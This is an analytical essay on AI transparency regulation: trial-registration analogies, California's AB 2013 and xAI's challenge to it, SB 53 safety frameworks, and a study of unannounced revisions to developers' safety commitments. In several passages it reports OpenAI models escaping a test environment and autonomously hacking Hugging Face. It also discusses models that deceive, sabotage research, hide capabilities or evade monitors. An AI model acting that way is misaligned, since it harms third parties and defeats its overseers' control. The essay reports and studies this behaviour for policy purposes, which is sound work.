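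An AI developer can likewise test in dozens of ways whether a model would help someone build a weapon, then describe only the reassuring results or set the pass mark after seeing the score. A duty modelled on trial registration would require developers to register each test and its pass mark beforehand and later report every result. Published safety plans do some of this, unless the developer reports selectively or rewrites its commitments. The duty would need adapting for AI, because a drug stays the same during a trial while developers keep changing a model in response to test results. Registration would therefore suit the final assessment before release better than everyday testing. Developers would have to give some test questions to a regulator in confidence, because a model could learn the answers from published questions.

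### Objections from companies and universities

The drug industry argued in 2004 that no new duty was needed because its own policy already forbade sponsors from suppressing findings (Albert, 2004). The paroxetine case made that hard to believe. The industry's more serious objection is commercial confidentiality, since a competitor that reads about a failed trial learns which approach to avoid without paying for a trial of its own.

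The American rules meet this objection partly by exempting phase 1 trials and partly by letting sponsors obtain a certificate that postpones reporting while a product awaits approval. In September 2019, 666 trials that would otherwise have been due to report had such a certificate. This compromise seems fair because it protects products in development without permanently hiding the evidence on drugs that doctors prescribe. The public also benefits when competitors learn from published results. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) argues that access to results keeps researchers from wasting resources on dead ends. Access also spares volunteers from joining a trial that has already failed elsewhere.

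A more damaging concession to confidentiality is that the registry does not reveal whether a trial forms part of an application to the FDA, which in some cases determines whether the law covers the trial. DeVito and colleagues had to leave those trials out of their analysis. An AI law that applied only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation would have the same weakness if developers could keep the amount they used secret.

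Universities object more to the work of reporting than to the loss of secrecy. Their researchers often run one or two small trials without staff to handle the paperwork, and TranspariMED notes that writing up a failed treatment does little for an academic career. The figures partly support the complaint. In the 2020 study, the odds of reporting on time were about twelve times as high for the sponsors with the most registered trials as for the smallest sponsors. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covered 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017, of which 69% led to a journal article but only 46% had results in the registry. Many academics evidently published their results without posting them in the registry, where others could easily check them.

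A proposal on the University of Oxford's website recommends that universities appoint a senior "transparency officer" to help researchers report results, and that they give academics credit for complete reporting when evaluating them. This costs money, but much less than running the trials. Prescrire reports that 69% of private-sector trials completed in France in 2021 had results in registries within three years, compared with only 21% of public-sector trials. The public hospitals of Greater Paris have since committed to publishing, by 2028, the results of every trial they funded.

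## Training data and xAI's lawsuit against California

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires AI developers to post summaries of their training data on their own websites. Developers write these summaries in their own words, which gives them more freedom than drug sponsors, who report trial results to a federal registry in largely standardized tables. Even so, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to overturn the law three days before it took effect, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). The case could determine what any American state may require AI developers to publish.

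### Twelve topics in California, one form in Europe

AB 2013 covers anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for the public in California, whether or not they charge for it. The statutory text also counts state and local agencies as developers (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*). According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the law has no exemption for small companies or for models whose parameters anyone can download. It does exempt systems used only for security, for operating aircraft or for national defence. The law applies to systems released as far back as January 2022.

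Developers must post a "high-level summary" that covers:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose
3. how many data points they contain, for which a range will do
4. what types of data points they contain
5. whether copyright, trademark or patent law protects any of the data, or all of it is in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
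7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
10. when it collected the data, and whether it is still collecting
11. when it first used the data
12. whether it used synthetic data, meaning data that software generated

The law does not define a dataset or specify how long a summary should be. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI complained that it could not tell whether to write "100 words or 100 pages". The law also does not require anyone to check that a summary is true, and it sets no penalty. In *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) expected the state's attorney general to enforce the law through California's Unfair Competition Law. As of January 2026, the attorney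 general had not issued guidance or brought a case.

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act places a similar duty on companies that offer general-purpose models, but they all fill in the same form, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies use it to report the types of data, their rough size, their sources, and what the company did to respect copyright and remove illegal content. They report size in very wide bands. For text, the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes.

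The Commission's rule on scraping goes further than anything in AB 2013. A company that collects material from the web with automated programs, or crawlers, must name its crawlers and list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies can list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A newspaper can therefore look for its own web address, but an illustrator with a small personal site will probably not find hers. The list also does not show which pages the crawler took from each domain.

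The European form is weaker than AB 2013 on licensed data. A company must state whether it has signed licences with rights holders but need not name the rights holders, whereas AB 2013 requires disclosure of the datasets' sources or owners. The Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026.

### What the published summaries disclose

So far, developers have read California's list narrowly. OpenAI's summary, as Popular AI describes it, sorts the data for all its systems into broad groups: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI's groups, which include public internet data and third-party material, are about as broad. The company told the court it had posted this "limited disclosure" as a precaution and feared that California would find it insufficient.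 Sokhansanj found Anthropic's summary also general, but less so than OpenAI's.

Summaries like these give some information about personal and synthetic data, but they hardly cover the first item on the list, because "public internet data" is not a source anyone can look up.

A copyright holder therefore learns little. According to Popular AI, an illustrator who wonders whether Grok trained on her drawings gets at best a dataset name and a collection period to check, because AB 2013 does not require a searchable list of works. A collection period that starts in 2018 rules out almost no works.

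A good summary of training data would help researchers find a model's weaknesses. *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) points out that collection dates show where a model's answers may be out of date. Sources help researchers judge whether somebody could have planted text to make the model misbehave, or whether the training data already contained the questions from a safety test, which would make the score meaningless. A group of AI researchers told the appeals court that such problems "cannot be reliably assessed from model outputs alone", according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law*.

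But most of this work requires the names of datasets. In 2023 David Thiel of Stanford University found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that supports California in the case, cites Thiel's work and argues that parents care whether a chatbot learned from such data. But a parent who reads that a model learned from public internet data doesn't know whether the developer used LAION-5B.

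A voter needs less detail. Someone who reads that OpenAI trains on information from users can decide whether privacy law should allow it. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) defends the law on this basis, arguing that it informs people "as both consumers and citizens". Comparing companies is harder, because each chooses its own categories and none has to disclose what share of its data it paid for.

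These summaries followed a poor year for voluntary disclosure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Alexander Wan and colleagues published in December 2025, scored 13 developers on how many of 100 kinds of information they disclosed. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024, but the two averages are not directly comparable because Wan and colleagues had changed the indicators and added companies, including xAI. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Developers disclosed least about how they build their models, including the training data and computation, though they also differed most from one another in this area. IBM's score suggests that a commercial developer can disclose a great deal, but IBM has less to lose from disclosure than a frontier developer whose rivals want to copy its methods.

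### Is a description of data property?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. xAI argues that the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them are trade secrets, and that AB 2013 would destroy the value of these secrets without compensation. For example, it says that every developer looking for legal text will think of the courts' own websites, but one that also uses a less obvious site may get a better model, and would lose that advantage if competitors knew about the site. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner tries to keep it secret, so xAI also describes its confidentiality agreements and limits on employees' access.

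The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Takings Clause. Monsanto had given the EPA health and safety data on its pesticides, and objected when Congress let the agency disclose them. The Court's answer depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. From 1972 to 1978 a statute guaranteed confidentiality, so disclosing data from those years could be a taking. After 1978 companies knew from the statute that the EPA might disclose their data, so those that applied to sell a pesticide anyway had accepted that condition.

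Dates matter a great deal under this test. xAI began developing models in early 2023, nearly a year before a legislator introduced AB 2013, and argues that it could not have seen the law coming. That argument is fair for Grok-1, which xAI released in November 2023, but much weaker for Grok-3 and Grok-4, which it released in 2025, after the governor had signed the bill. Hattingh doubts the argument even for the early models, because regulation of AI was only beginning, California already required disclosures about cleaning products, cookware and pesticides, and no law had promised to protect summaries of training data.

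xAI also makes a bolder claim, that forced disclosure is a taking in itself, as when a government seizes land for a road. A court that accepted this would not weigh the public benefit at all. Hattingh knows of no trade-secret case that anyone has won on this theory. California can also reply that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state. This reply works less well for models that companies released before the law existed, since they can no longer choose to stay out of the market.

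A better precedent for xAI is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court ruled against a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose the ingredients of each brand. California's supporters often compare AB 2013 to an ingredient label, and the tobacco case shows that a state cannot always require such a label. But the Massachusetts law required companies to list every ingredient in order of quantity. Hattingh argues that a developer can comply with AB 2013 by stating that it filters its data, without revealing how the filter works.

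On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued, holding that xAI had not identified its secrets specifically enough (PPC Land, 2026). He criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). Courts can take evidence in confidence, so a company can describe a secret to a judge without making it public. xAI's own motion cites an order that protected training data in a lawsuit against OpenAI. The company can still return with specifics, so the ruling does not settle whether requiring a more detailed summary would be a taking.

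### Three tests for compelled speech

xAI's other main argument rests on the First Amendment, which protects a speaker's choice to stay silent as well as the freedom to speak. Courts have three tests for laws that force a company to speak, which Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain. Strict scrutiny is the default. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. For commercial speech, such as advertising, courts use an intermediate test named after the *Central Hudson* case. The state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without going further than necessary.

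The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to disclose this. Under this test, a state may compel a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Courts uphold most disclosure laws they review under it.

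The word "uncontroversial" became important in the 2018 case *NIFLA v. Becerra*. California had required crisis pregnancy centres, which try to dissuade women from having abortions, to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because abortion is controversial. Lower courts have since extended this reasoning to scientific disputes. They have struck down cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Yet in 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld a notice about radiation from mobile phones.

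The same court's decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is the greatest threat to AI disclosure laws. California had required social media companies to report how they dealt with categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court treated these reports as political opinion rather than commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement. The judges suggested that a state could make a company publish its existing rules, but could not make it explain its views in categories the state had chosen.

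Bernal thought AB 2013 was more like a product disclosure because it helps people compare models on the market. xAI had cited a legislative analysis to argue that the law was really an attempt to root out bias. Bernal noted that the analysis's language about bias came from a supporter's testimony and that the statute does not require developers to discuss bias. He nevertheless applied *Central Hudson*, reasoning that the Supreme Court had used *Zauderer* only for misleading advertising. He also warned that xAI still had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

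That choice of test is open to question. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology points out that the Ninth Circuit held in the mobile phone case that *Zauderer* applies even where the state is not trying to prevent deception. In 2025 the same court upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report information about their prices, and the drug industry has asked the Supreme Court to review that decision. Its petition, PhRMA (2026), objects that the judges accepted the aim of correcting "information asymmetries" as reason enough for the law. In June 2026 the justices asked for the federal government's view of the petition, a sign that they might take the case, as Morgan explains in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (2026).

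Under *Zauderer*, a state could probably require AI developers to disclose facts they already know about their products, such as where their data came from, when they collected it and whether they train on users' conversations, and to publish policies they already have. Under *Central Hudson*, a state could still require many of these facts, but it would have to justify how much it asks for. Whether a model learned from personal information obviously matters to users, but it would be harder to defend requiring the number of data points, or AB 2013's instruction that a summary is "not limited to" the 12 topics.

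Very few disclosure requirements would survive strict scrutiny, perhaps only a narrow warning about an immediate danger to life. Laws that require a developer to give its opinion are the most likely to face it. The Ninth Circuit used it to block a California law that made online services assess the risks their products pose to children. An AI law that requires a company to assess its model for bias could also be blocked. It is harder to predict how courts would treat a duty to assess catastrophic risk. That duty also requires a judgement, but help with building a weapon is a less political subject than harmful content, and the company would not be judging other people's speech.

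The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI. The court is deciding only whether to suspend the law for now, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling for xAI would endanger state laws on frontier safety in California, New York and Illinois. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group that backs California, told Transformer that xAI would probably lose but that a defeat for the state would close off "a whole avenue of public transparency". Even the intermediate test would give companies stronger grounds to sue and delay new laws.

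### Rivals, copyright suits and confidential filing

A commercial argument underlies xAI's constitutional ones. A developer spends heavily to find good data, and a rival that learns where the data came from can get it for less money. xAI adds that disclosure doesn't help consumers, because they judge a model by its answers, and that test results would be more useful to them. xAI is probably right that few people choose a chatbot by its datasets. But someone deciding whether to use a model may want to know if it trains on personal information, and researchers can use facts about the data to check whether the test results are reliable.

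California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has named no secret it would have to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic have complied without apparent harm. This is a good defence in court, and accepting vaguer summaries would make the law even easier to defend, but illustrators and researchers would learn less from them. The state could win the case and still be left with the "impact gap" that Shen and colleagues describe, in which companies comply and nothing changes.

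Developers also have reason to fear copyright suits. If a company discloses that it trained on a dataset of books, writers whose books are in the dataset learn that they may have a claim. This is a benefit of disclosure if the company broke the law. But American courts have not settled when training on copyrighted work is lawful, so a developer might pay to defend conduct that turns out to be legal. Authors who sue can already obtain details of training data through the court, under confidentiality orders. A public summary mainly helps those who have not sued and cannot tell whether they have a case.

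One compromise is to give the sensitive details to a regulator instead of publishing them, as the AI Act does with technical documents that the EU's AI Office can request. Hattingh thinks this could serve part of the public interest. The illustrator could not read the filing, but it would protect secrets, and a regulator could compare the summary with the company's records, which nobody does under AB 2013. This approach might also be safer under the First Amendment. According to the legal newsletter Part of the Appeal, the Ninth Circuit applies strict scrutiny to reports to the government only if they require a political or ideological statement.

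A law could divide the information by who needs it, requiring developers to name their datasets and main web sources publicly and to file the proportions and cleaning methods, which are closer to a recipe, in confidence. xAI would still object, since it counts the sources themselves among its secrets. Letting developers wait a few years after a model's release to name their most valuable sources might help, much as American rules let drug companies postpone trial results while a product awaits approval. However, a developer may still be using the same data to train its next model.

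## Published safety plans under California's SB 53

California has a second disclosure law for AI developers, SB 53, which covers the damage a model could do rather than the data used to train it. Since 1 January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for preventing catastrophes, known as a safety framework. Each developer writes its own plan, does not need state approval for it, and can change it later.

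Before SB 53, the legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047. According to Lawfare, it would have required outside audits and a way to shut a model down, and would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom shared the bill's aim but vetoed it in 2024 because he thought it restricted every use of frontier AI and did not suit the pace of the technology. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025), his veto statement called for rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

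Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. State senator Scott Wiener, who had sponsored SB 1047, introduced SB 53 to put the recommendations into law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the new bill's approach "very light-touch".

### Who must publish what

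The statute, reproduced in AGORA's legal database as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

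The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice to one person at a time would fall outside the definition, however many people it harmed in total.

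Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they approach ten topics. These include how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, how it responds when they have, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects the model's parameters from theft. The statute prescribes the topics but very little of the content. A company that promised to consult outside assessors "where appropriate" would probably meet the requirement on that topic.

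A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Smaller frontier developers need to give only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Large ones must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Companies can meet the reporting requirement with the system cards they already publish. They may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of material removed and explain why, and keep the full text for five years.

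Developers must publish this report only when they release a model, so a model that a company uses solely for its own work does not need one. Instead, a large developer must privately send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office.

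SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time. The ban partly answers O'Neill's complaint that publication does nothing about deception, although the law assigns nobody to check the statements. Evidence of a lie would most likely come from an employee, and the law protects staff who work on catastrophic risk if they report a violation to the attorney general.

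Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which applies only to large developers and is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that just meets the revenue threshold and a far smaller share for the leading developers, so a single fine would matter to them mainly as bad publicity.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely copies SB 53. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, New York requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

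### Promises that developers can rewrite

Several developers had published frameworks voluntarily before SB 53, and a company that broke its commitments risked only embarrassment. Under SB 53, a large developer must write, implement and comply with its framework, so breaking a commitment in it can now lead to a fine.

This arrangement spares legislators from deciding which test result makes a model too dangerous, a question whose answer may change within months. It may also be easier to defend in court, because the judges in *X Corp. v. Bonta* suggested that a state could make a company publish its existing rules.

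But a company that makes a precise promise now takes on a legal risk that a rival with a vague one avoids. Companies can also withdraw a promise. When a large developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the state has no power to reject the justification. On a plain reading of the law, a developer could drop a safeguard, release a model without it and publish the change a few weeks later, as long as it made no misleading statement in the meantime.

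SB 53 doesn't require companies to keep old versions of their safety frameworks online, so readers who want to see what changed may have to rely on whoever saved a copy. In drug trials, by contrast, a federal registry keeps a record when a sponsor changes its primary outcome.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, although the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, in case they act deceptively, sabotage safety research or hide what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group,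 alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report for the new model. OpenAI had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement to conclude that the model lacked this ability.

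The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, did not find the wording ambiguous.

OpenAI's reading may be correct, but the company wrote the rule, interpreted it and designed the tests that determined whether it applied. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 does not require ambiguous frameworks to be read against the developer. Adding that requirement would give developers a reason to write clearly.

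The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no outcome appears to have been made public since. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, raised the complaint again in July, after two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The models reportedly worked on their own for days, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were now.

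The hack raised a similar question about a more serious promise, the commitment in OpenAI's framework to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several safety experts who said the models seemed to have reached that level. Johnston agreed but saw room for dispute, because the threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws in this attack might not have qualified. OpenAI did not answer the question directly and promised a technical report.

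In August OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that the company had paused some internal work until its security improved. The framework may therefore have influenced what the company did. Outsiders still could not tell why Astra had reached the threshold even though the models that hacked Hugging Face had not.

It is not obvious which promises the law covers. Fortune described OpenAI's framework as legally binding in February and as a voluntary commitment in July. Companies can add to the confusion by publishing several safety documents. Anthropic, for example, has both a Frontier Compliance Framework that closely follows SB 53's wording and an older, better-known Responsible Scaling Policy.

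### Changes that the changelog leaves out

A justification tells the public why a framework changed, but readers also need to know what changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much readers could learn about the changes from developers' own explanations. Zhu collected the frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Seven of them had issued more than one version, which gave Zhu 12 pairs of successive versions to compare and 710 commitments to trace, including new ones.

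A commitment, for Zhu, is any statement in which a company undertakes to do something, whether it says "must" or only "may". A change to one is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold, who has to act, how firmly the company binds itself, what it will disclose or what follows from a test result. Zhu then read the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, and sorted the material changes into three groups:

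- announced, if a reader of the account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction
- partly announced, if the account named the commitment or its general type but not the direction or substance of the change
- silent, if the account did not identify the change at all

Zhu calculates two "silent revision rates" from these groups:

strict rate = (partly announced + silent) ÷ all material changes

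lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Suppose a company makes 50 material changes to its framework. Its changelog lists 18 of them, covers another 17 only with vague phrases such as "we updated our security commitments", and omits 15. The strict rate counts both the vaguely covered and the omitted changes, so it is (17 + 15) ÷ 50, or 64%. The lenient rate counts only the omitted changes, so it is 15 ÷ 50, or 30%.

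Zhu found these same overall rates in the real frameworks. Eight of the 12 pairs came with some account of the revision, and together they contained 392 material changes, of which 134 were partly announced and 118 were silent. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account of its revisions, so Zhu left its 88 material changes out of the rates.

An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from 2020–2024 rates. The next version dropped the number and the dates, while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to test its models. A later version of its framework made outside testing discretionary, and OpenAI did not include this change among the 12 items in its changelog. Meta, by contrast, stated openly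 that it had changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

Of 306 changes to existing commitments across all 12 pairs, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. If the 173 new commitments are also counted, those 230 changes make up 48% of all material changes. New commitments do not necessarily make up for lost ones, since a promise to publish a report is a poor substitute for a promise to pause.

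Zhu also found that companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies mentioned both kinds of change about equally often, but they were less likely to say that a commitment had become weaker than to say that one had become stronger. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, since the people who write changelogs may be more enthusiastic about the measures they have added.

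#### How far to trust the numbers

The measurements depend on many judgements, and Claude, Anthropic's language model, made most of them first. It coded all 710 commitments under Zhu's written rules. Zhu checked 244 of them individually and accepted the rest after a sample of 45 produced one correction. Zhu later re-examined 249 on which repeat runs by Claude had disagreed. No other person coded the documents independently, and Claude's assessments included Anthropic's own frameworks. Zhu has released the coding and the passages so that others can check them.

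The hardest judgement was whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. On a sample, two other Claude models agreed with Zhu's final codes less often than the usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. Their strict rates were similar, though, at 52% and 55% against Zhu's 58% for the same sample. The lenient rate was much less stable, falling from 53% before the re-examination to 30% after it, mostly because Zhu moved changes from silent to partly announced.

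The rates also depend on the unit counted. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The safest conclusion is that a reader of these accounts would miss, or learn only partly about, roughly half to two thirds of the material changes. The share that is completely hidden is far less certain.

#### A duty to list every change

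Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, so that readers can check the list against the text. At present, a company can satisfy SB 53 by explaining why it made its framework more flexible, without identifying the promises it dropped. Revisions published after the law took effect had a strict rate of 67%, compared with 60% for earlier ones. Five pairs after and three before are too few to show that the law made anything worse, but there is no sign that it helped.

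The easiest way to comply would be to publish a redline, a copy of the document that marks every insertion and deletion. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions. Zhu traced one of those revisions in full and found that the redline marked all five material changes, including two that Anthropic had not properly announced in the accompanying prose. But Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, which contained 86 material changes, 58 of them unannounced under the strict measure.

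A redline does not show which edits matter, and a company could hide an important deletion among dozens of punctuation corrections. A list of material changes is more useful, but the company must judge what is material and might resist describing its own revision as a weakening. A sensible law would require a redline for every revision, because producing one involves no judgement, and also a list of any changes to thresholds, safeguards and consequences. It should also require companies to keep old versions available. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of its compliance framework, so outsiders cannot check the changelog against them.

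### Models that only the developer uses

The public learns least about the models that developers use only internally. This matters more as developers hand over more of their research to AI, because a faulty or compromised model could corrupt the training of its successors before anyone outside the company knew it existed. SB 53's quarterly summaries cover this risk, but the law does not specify what they should contain.

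Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, offer a list. It covers models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research, producing training data or testing other models, even if the public can use them too. They sort the information into four categories:

- capabilities: how the internal models relate to released ones, how they score on tests of AI research skill, and what share of the computing used to run models internally goes to them
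- usage: what tasks the models do, how long they work without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews
- safety measures: how the company monitors the models, and whether it has tested if they can fool the monitors
- governance: which uses it forbids, roughly how many employees have access, and how it responds to worrying behaviour

The usage figures seem especially valuable because they can give officials specific questions to ask, unlike a general statement that the company considers internal risk low. For example, if the share of changes to a training process reviewed by human experts fell from 90% in one quarter to 40% in the next, an official could ask why.

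Disclosure also carries risks here. Reporting a shift of computing power towards internal research could reveal a company's strategy, and rivals might speed up their own research in response. Details of monitoring could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, to evade it. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside parties, sometimes after a short delay. They point out that companies already release some of this information voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that its staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from one of its models. They concede that no such arrangement removes the risk to a company's reputation if a regulator dislikes what it reads, but any useful oversight carries that risk.

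Under SB 53, the summaries about internal use would go to the Office of Emergency Services and probably no further. The law exempts them from California's public records act. It lets officials share incident and whistleblower reports with the legislature and requires anonymised annual accounts of both, but it makes no similar provision for the summaries about internal use. Voters therefore cannot tell whether the office has read or questioned them. An annual public digest would partly fix this without revealing any company's methods.

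### Disclosure first, or safety rules first

SB 53 sets no level of risk that a developer must stay below, and its defenders think this is right for now. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes an "evidence dilemma". If a state regulates too early, it may entrench measures that do not work, and if it waits, it may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure would produce the evidence for better rules later, while companies use their own expertise to manage the risks. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) had presented the law as a blueprint for such measures when it passed. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey similarly calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes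 faster than detailed rules can.

One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI, all of which have an interest in the law. The report's argument still deserves an answer on its merits, and SB 1047's critics had a point that nobody in 2024 knew which safeguards would suit the models of 2026.

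Critics say the law asks for too little. Johnston summarised it as a duty to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", describe it honestly and follow it. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that the bill became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry and lost provisions on safety and liability. Georgetown's Massive Data Institute considers two of three important Californian AI disclosure laws retreats from stricter regulation, and warns against treating first steps as the limit of regulation. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face hack and that Wiener thought this was a mistake.

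The claim that SB 53 displaced SB 1047 is the weaker part of this criticism. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, the stricter bill, a year before he signed SB 53, so the realistic alternative in 2025 may have been no law. SB 53 also has not stopped legislators from going further. Illinois has since added annual audits to a similar law. In California, Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator have proposed a bill that would impose "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

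OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing and to meet stricter cybersecurity requirements. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that such rules could become a "moat" protecting large developers from smaller competitors, though he allowed that the protections might be necessary. The law's $500 million revenue threshold would prevent much of this advantage for large developers, as long as legislators kept it.

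The criticism that the law demands too little is harder to dismiss, because it concerns the quality of the evidence the law's defenders rely on. The legislature found that the public needed "standardized, and objective reporting", but the law lets each developer choose its own tests and thresholds, which makes the reports hard to compare.

SB 53 also provides for little verification. It gives no agency the power to inspect a developer or test its models. The attorney general can demand documents in an investigation. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident in September 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), but the damage had already happened. Ziosi and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the state receives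 enough information about serious incidents.

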